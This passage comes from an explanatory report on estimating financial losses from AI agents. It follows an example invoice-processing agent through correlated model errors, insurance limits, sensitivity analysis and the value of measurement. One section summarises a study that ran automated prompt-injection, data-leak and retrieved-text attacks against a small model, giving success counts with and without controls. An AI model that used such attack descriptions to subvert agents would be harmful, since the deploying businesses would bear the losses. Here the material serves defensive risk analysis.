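The invoice company can add this switch to step 1. Suppose that in 2% of years, an update to the model makes the agent misread a discount field on 1.5% of invoices. The clerks don't notice because their screen shows the agent's reading. The company discovers the problem after 10,000 invoices, or about five weeks, when suppliers start to complain. By then the agent has made 150 uncaught errors, which cost $300,000 at $2,000 each. On average, this adds $6,000 a year to the loss.

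| | No common cause | Same extra loss spread over all years | Common cause in 2% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $42,700 | $48,700 | $48,700 |
| Chance of a loss above $100,000 | 7.0% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Above $250,000 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Three extra errors in every year hardly change the chance of a very bad year, but the same number of errors from a single faulty update roughly doubles the chance of losing more than $250,000. In this example, the clerks' check also misses the errors from the update. If the company assumed its usual 90% catch rate, it would estimate the loss from the update at only $30,000.

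A working attack has a similar effect. Suppose ten exposed runs in a year each have an independent 0.67% chance of a takeover and a 50% chance that the clerks catch it. The company would lose $200,000 about once in 30 years. Now suppose instead that one fraudster sends all ten injections, using the same text, which either always works or never does. About once in 150 years, all ten takeovers would succeed, the clerks would catch about half, and the company would lose about $1 million. The expected loss is $6,700 a year in both cases.

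Common causes are an even bigger problem for an insurer, which relies on bad years at one customer coinciding with good years at others. Each invoice company's yearly loss has a standard deviation of about $85,000. If an insurer covered 1,000 such companies with independent losses, the average loss per company would have a standard deviation of only $2,700. Xu and colleagues show that with a common cause, the variance of the average never falls below

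q × (1 − q) × (mean systemic loss − mean ordinary loss)².

With a 2% chance of a $300,000 difference, the standard deviation is at least $42,000 per company, no matter how many companies the insurer covers. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop as well as accurate prices.

The concern is practical, because three language model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from some shared causes for now, such as a failure at the model's provider. This exclusion would protect the insurer but leave the invoice company to bear the loss from the faulty update.

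Spreading customers across several providers would help only if different models failed in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
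|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on an answer marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so random choice is a low baseline.

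Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every employer were presumably unsuitable, so rejecting them was not an error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the average. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using the same design effect as for clustered attempts, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones,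 compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The human figures come from other research on different questions, so the gap is approximate.

Neither work tested agents with tools or estimated how often two models make harmful errors at the same time. Models' tendency to pick the same wrong answer also differs from a sudden failure after an update, which affects only one provider's customers. The results are a reason to doubt that a portfolio spread over three providers contains three independent risks, but an analyst can't estimate q from them. The analyst has to try several values of q and show how much losses in the worst years change.

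### A published simulation of security controls

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, used attack tests to produce a loss exceedance curve. They built a question-answering service that looks up documents and passes them to a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The documents contained 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They then used Garak, an automated attack tool, to try five types of attack.

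Moulton and colleagues repeated the tests with three controls. Access control made the personal data unavailable to the service. A redaction program removed names and other sensitive details from documents before the model read them. Guardrails checked the model's finished answer against a list of rules.

The study estimated each attack's probability of success with Laplace's rule. It modeled the loss from a successful attack with a triangular distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, using a 2024 IBM report on data breaches. In each of 10,000 trials, the simulation randomly determined whether an attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the distribution.

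| Attack | Attempts | Successes without controls | With access control | With redaction | With guardrails | Loss: minimum, most likely, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 |
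| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 | $100, $1,000, $10,000 |
| Prompts written by an attack model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $500, $5,000, $100,000 |
| **Total expected loss** | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 | |
| **Return on control** | | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 | |

The return on control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's cost, which the study sets at $30,000 per control. Access control reduced the expected loss by 94%, a return of $9.83 for every dollar spent.

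The expected losses can be checked without a simulation. A triangular distribution's mean is the average of its three values, so a leak of personal data costs $185,000 on average. Multiplying each attack's mean loss by its Laplace estimate and adding the results gives $313,645, almost exactly the simulated total. The same calculation shows that the guardrails' reported saving of $1,456 and return of 0.05 are only sampling error from the 10,000 trials. With guardrails, four of the attacks succeeded as often as before and the fifth succeeded slightly more often, so the expected loss should have risen by about $100.

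The most important omission is exposure, or how often a company is attacked. The total of $313,712 assumes that attackers try each of the five attacks once, but the study describes the $30,000 as an annualized cost. The return of 9.83 therefore applies to a company that faces one round of these attacks every year. Access control would break even with one round about every ten years, and redaction with one every six. A company attacked 20 times a year would get a much higher return, so a particular company can't work out from the study's figures how much a control is worth to it.

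The study also treats each Laplace estimate as the true probability. With one attack per trial, this makes no difference, because drawing the probability first and then the outcome gives the same overall chance of success. It would matter in a simulation of a whole year. After 0 leaks in 50 attempts with redaction, Laplace's rule gives a leak probability of 1.9%. With 20 attacks a year at that fixed rate, the chance of three or more leaks is 0.6%. If the simulation instead draws the rate once a year from the corresponding beta distribution, the chance is 2.0%, about three times as high.

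Moulton and colleagues also assumed that the three controls cost the same, so that only the reduction in loss would affect the comparison. The return on control therefore ranks them in the same order as their savings and adds no information about which is the best purchase. If access control cost more than 1.64 times as much as redaction, redaction would have the higher return. Access control could easily cost that much, because a company has to decide who may see each document and keep those permissions up to date.

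The 94% reduction also depends on how the study represented access control. The study blocked the personal data for everyone, so it couldn't test whether an authorized employee would still get an answer, or whether an attacker could misuse that employee's access. It is also unclear why direct prompt injections fell from 500 successes to none. One passage describes a control that only hides documents, which wouldn't normally stop a model from following a user's instructions, while another describes a policy that also denies or rewrites requests, which could block the injections.

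A company could reuse the method more safely than the numbers. Success rates of 100% on a very small model aren't a reasonable estimate for an agent built on a current frontier model, and the loss figures come from data breaches, not diverted payments. The invoice company could test its own agent with and without a control, draw the rates once for each simulated year, include its exposure rate and use the control's actual price. Using the same random draws for both versions would help keep sampling error from being mistaken for a saving.

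## Which inputs the loss estimate depends on most

The invoice company can't refine all its inputs at once, and sensitivity analysis helps it decide which refinement would change the loss estimate most. It could run more tests, search old invoices for injections, plant bad payments in its clerks' queue, or collect better data on what a fraud costs.

The simplest measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the loss when an input rises by 1%. In the loss equation, a rate's elasticity equals its branch's share of the expected loss. Errors account for $20,000 of the original $25,000 point estimate, so a 10% higher harmful error rate adds $2,000, or 8%, which is an elasticity of 0.8. A 10% higher attack success rate (ASR) adds $500, or 2%, which is an elasticity of 0.2. The exposure rate and the severity of an injection have the same elasticity as the ASR because the equation multiplies the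 three together. These values change with the estimate. In the simulation, which uses the full distributions, injections make up 42% of the $42,700 expected loss, so the ASR's elasticity rises to 0.42.

The catch rate needs more care because the loss depends on what the checks miss. A fall in the clerks' catch rate from 90% to 89% raises the loss from errors by 10%, but a fall from 99% to 98% doubles it. A company that relies on a nearly perfect check therefore has to measure its catch rate precisely. Even if the clerks caught all of 300 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

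### Small elasticities and wide intervals

Ranking inputs by elasticity assumes that each could be wrong by the same percentage. The exposure rate's elasticity is only a quarter of the error rate's, but the company knows much less about the exposure rate.

Arnot, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment*, found the same pattern when they modeled how 12,619 chemicals reach people through air, water and food. Emissions contributed the most uncertainty, although their elasticity was an unremarkable 1, meaning that human exposure rises in proportion to emissions. For a typical chemical, the 95% range for emissions extended a factor of 500 above and below the median, compared with a factor of 10 for the chemical's tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water. These ranges came largely from professional judgment.

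An analyst can account for both elasticity and width by moving one input across its interval while holding the others at their central values. This method gave the ranges of $2,400 to $72,000 a year for errors and $500 to $50,000 for injections, but the first used a 95% interval and the second a 90% interval. The next table uses 90% intervals for all the inputs. The intervals for the three rates come from the simulation's distributions, and those for the checks and severities are new guesses.

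| Input | Elasticity | 90% interval | Total annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful error rate | 0.8 | 0.029% to 0.277% | $10,700 to $60,300 |
| Exposure rate | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $20,500 to $70,000 |
| Share of errors missed | 0.8 | 5% to 20% | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| Severity, errors | 0.8 | $1,000 to $4,000 | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| Severity, injections | 0.2 | $50,000 to $800,000 | $21,300 to $40,000 |
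| ASR | 0.2 | 0.08% to 1.7% | $20,800 to $37,000 |
| Share of injections missed | 0.2 | 33% to 75% | $23,300 to $27,500 |

The error rate and the exposure rate move the total by almost the same amount, about $50,000, despite their different elasticities.

This method can't show what happens when two inputs are high together. Raising only the exposure rate to the top of its interval adds $45,000 to the loss, and raising only the ASR adds $12,000. Raising both adds $165,000, because the equation multiplies them.

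Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, consider the one-at-a-time method adequate only for linear models. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed used it. They also point out that if each of ten inputs has a range, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time only reaches points within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball occupies only 0.25% of the cube's volume.

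The method can hide an important input, as a model of Great Britain's power grid shows. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often the grid's frequency will fall below safe levels. Varying a spread parameter changed one estimate by a factor of 2.9, while varying a bias correction had no effect, but only because the central case used a submodel that ignores the correction. In combinations that used the other submodel, high bias and high spread produced very high rates, which raised the overall mean.

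### Dividing up the variance

A better method lets all the inputs vary together and divides the variance of the result among them. For a product, an analyst can do this by hand, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(injection loss) = ln(runs) + ln(exposure rate) + ln(ASR) + ln(share missed) + ln(severity)

If the inputs are independent, their variances on this scale add up. An input whose 90% interval extends a factor f above and below its median has a log variance of (ln(f)/1.645)². Treating all the inputs as lognormal, which is only approximately right for the ASR, gives these shares for the injection branch:

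| Input | Factor each way | Log variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 10 | 1.96 | 54% |
| ASR | 4.7 | 0.88 | 24% |
| Severity | 4 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Share missed | 1.5 | 0.06 | 2% |

The total variance is 3.61, so the 90% interval for the injection loss extends a factor of about 23 each way. If the company learned the exact exposure rate, the factor would fall to about 8. Learning the exact ASR would reduce it only to about 15.

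The hand calculation doesn't work for the company's total loss, because the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. It also fails if an insurance policy has a deductible or a limit. In those cases, and whenever the analyst wants the variance in dollars, Sobol indices can divide it up. Each input has two:

first-order index = Var(E[L | this input]) / Var(L)

total index = E[Var(L | all the other inputs)] / Var(L)

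Here L is the loss, E is an average and Var is a variance. The first-order index is the share of the variance in L that would disappear, on average, if we learned the input's true value. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the true values of all the other inputs. It is larger than the first-order index when the input interacts with others.

A simulation can estimate both indices in five steps:

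1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, with one column per input and thousands of rows.
2. For each input, make a table C by copying B and replacing that input's column with the one from A.
3. Calculate the loss for every row of every table.
4. For the first-order index, divide the covariance between the losses from A and C by the variance of the loss. Matching rows of A and C share only the chosen input.
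5. For the total index, divide the covariance between the losses from B and C by the variance, and subtract the result from 1. Matching rows of B and C share every input except the chosen one.

*Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) uses this approach with 50,000 random samples of its parameters. With three uncertain rates and 50,000 rows per table, the invoice company would need 250,000 calculations, which a computer can do in seconds. For slow models, *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends first building an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. It also warns that Sobol indices require independent inputs. If the exposure rate and the ASR are correlated, the company needs a version that allows for correlation, such as the Kucherenko indices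 in *Plant-level carbon accounting of China's pulp and paper industry via multimodal fusion*.

The invoice agent's equation is simple enough that the indices can be calculated exactly. The next table divides the variance of the expected annual loss among the three uncertain rates, with catch rates and severities fixed as in the simulation. The last column assumes that the exposure rate can't exceed 1 in 1,000.

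| Source of variance | Full lognormal exposure rate | Exposure rate cut off at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate alone | 53% | 28% |
| ASR alone | 6% | 13% |
| Exposure rate and ASR interacting | 35% | 18% |
| Harmful error rate alone | 7% | 41% |

With the full distribution, the total index for exposure is about 87% and the error rate hardly matters, but with the cutoff, the error rate has the largest share. The ranking therefore depends on exposure rates that the company considers only 5% likely.

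### Average years and worst years

The most important input also depends on which result the company cares about. Errors account for most of the expected loss, but they almost never cause a very bad year by themselves. Halving each rate in the simulation shows the difference:

| Change | Expected annual loss | Chance of a loss above $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $42,700 | 1.7% |
| Halve the harmful error rate | $30,300 | 1.3% |
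| Halve the ASR | $33,900 | 0.7% |

A manager who wants to reduce the average cost per invoice should work on errors first, while an insurer that pays only for losses above $250,000 should care more about injections. Trout and colleagues note that insurers need much larger capital reserves when losses vary more, even if the expected loss is the same. They also warn that rare, severe events could come to dominate the expected loss from AI agents if those events are not controlled. In that case, a ranking of inputs based on ordinary years would be wrong even for the average loss.

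### What published analyses found

Published models of AI and cyber losses differ in which input matters most. Murray and colleagues analyzed nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and damage per attack. They first estimated how much each factor contributed to the increase in risk from AI. Because the factors multiply, each one's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its value with AI to its value without. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their success rate by half, the risk would triple, and the number of attackers would account for ln(2)/ln(3), or 63%, of the increase.

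None of the four factors was the main driver in all nine models, and attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any of them. Murray and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of total risk shifts when one factor is known, and found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. In eight of the nine models, the estimates of AI's effect came from simulated experts, whose ranges tended to be narrower than people's. The researchers suspect that damage per attack has a heavier tail than their method captures, so its true contribution could be larger.

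In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the share of deployments that were viable depended heavily on the cost of insuring against bad years. They counted a deployment as viable if its value to the customer covered expected claims, administration, any controls, and an extra charge for the worst 5% of losses. Without controls, all deployments were viable when that charge was zero, but only 51.5% were viable at the highest charge. Choosing the best control for each deployment raised the share at the highest charge to 67.5%. The loss severities came from scenarios based on public incidents, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

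Testing inputs over narrow ranges can also make them all seem unimportant. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates firms that adopt and insure AI, varied its main loss and pricing inputs by only about 10% each way. This is a reasonable test of the simulation's stability, but it can't identify the most uncertain input. Saltelli and colleagues advise checking whether analysts have shrunk or inflated their input ranges, because ranges that reflect the real uncertainty can make the result inconveniently wide.

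Interactions don't always matter as much as they do for the invoice agent. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) models losses from downtime and delayed products rather than from AI errors or attacks. For its three example companies, the first-order indices added up to 0.92, 0.92 and 0.89, so interactions explained about a tenth of the variance. For the invoice agent, the indices add up to about 0.65 with the full exposure distribution.

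### Break-even rates

An uncertain input matters to a decision only if its plausible values lead to different choices. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) recommends changing the probabilities that rest on judgment and checking whether the best set of security controls changes too. For a single safeguard, the analyst can directly calculate the error or injection rate at which its cost equals the losses it prevents.

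Suppose an automatic check costs $6,000 a year and stops half of the errors that the clerks miss. It saves

½ × 100,000 × error rate × 10% × $2,000 = error rate × $10 million.

The check breaks even at an error rate of 0.06%. The invoice company estimates a rate of 0.125%, with a 79% chance that the true rate is above 0.06%. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the use of language models in security work, describes a rule for adopting a tool only if the probability of a positive return exceeds a set level. If the company required 90%, it would reject the check, even though the expected saving of $12,500 is about twice the cost and the company can lose at most $6,000 a year. The rule makes more sense when a bad outcome could threaten the business.

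The same approach works for deciding whether to pay for a more reliable agent. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) calculates the extra reliability an agent needs by dividing its extra cost per task by the expected cost of a failure. If a new version of the invoice agent costs 5 cents more per invoice, and a harmful error costs $200 on average after the clerks' checks, the new version must reduce the error rate by 0.025 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.075%, to break even. By Miller's formula, the company would need about 220,000 runs of each version to detect that difference reliably, so it can't tell from any test it can afford whether the new version breaks even.

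Some safeguards are worth their cost only for certain invoices. Xu and colleagues recommend intervening when the expected claim avoided is at least as large as the added cost. Suppose a second review costs $5 and stops half of the remaining errors. For an ordinary invoice, with a 0.01% chance of an uncaught error, the review is worthwhile only if an error would cost at least $100,000. For a risky invoice, with an error rate of 0.8% before checks, the threshold is $12,500. In a test on 1,000 records of real programming agents, Xu and colleagues' selective rule reviewed 18.8% of cases. Its average loss in the worst 5% of cases was the same as that of a panel of AI reviewers that examined 51.3%. The researchers again used their own rules to assign these losses.

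### What to measure next

More data can be worth money to the company if it might change either of two decisions. The company plans to buy the $6,000 error check because the expected saving is higher than the cost. It plans to reject the $10,000 filter, which would halve the ASR, because the expected saving is only about $8,900.

Another 1,000 clean test runs would not change either decision. Even if they contained no errors, the estimated error rate would fall only to 0.083%, and the check would still save more than it costs. The company would need about 2,200 more runs with no errors before dropping the check. Clean runs also provide no information about injections.

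Better exposure data could reverse the decision about the filter. Updating the ASR from 0.5% to 0.67% lowers the filter's break-even point from 40 exposed runs a year to 30. Under the company's distribution, there is a 22% chance of more than 30. In those cases, buying the filter would gain about $20,000 on average after its cost. Otherwise, the company would reject the filter as planned. Knowing the exposure rate exactly would therefore be worth about 22% of $20,000, or $4,300 a year.

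| Information | Decision | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more clean runs | Error check | $0 |
| Exact harmful error rate | Error check | $430 |
| 1,000 more injection attempts | Filter | $1,700 |
| Exact ASR | Filter | $2,300 |
| Exact exposure rate | Filter | $4,300 |

The third row assumes new scenarios with 30 attempts each, so that clustering makes the 1,000 attempts equivalent to about 333 independent ones.

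No company can learn its exposure rate exactly, so $4,300 is an upper limit on the value of measuring it. A search of last year's invoices would provide only part of that value, because it would miss injections with unfamiliar wording. The figure also depends on the upper end of the exposure distribution. If the rate can't exceed 1 in 1,000, the value drops to about $1,300, which is still about twice the value of knowing the ASR. A search that takes a clerk one day would probably be worth doing in either case.

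An insurer may value information for a different reason, because it has to set a price for each customer. Xu and colleagues define the value of an agent's recorded actions as the amount by which they reduce squared pricing error. Suppose half of a product's customers have expected claims of $1,000 and the other half $9,000. A flat price of $5,000 is wrong by $4,000 for every customer, and records that separated the two groups would remove that error. For the invoice company, a more precise loss estimate is valuable only if it leads to a different purchase, limit or insurance policy.
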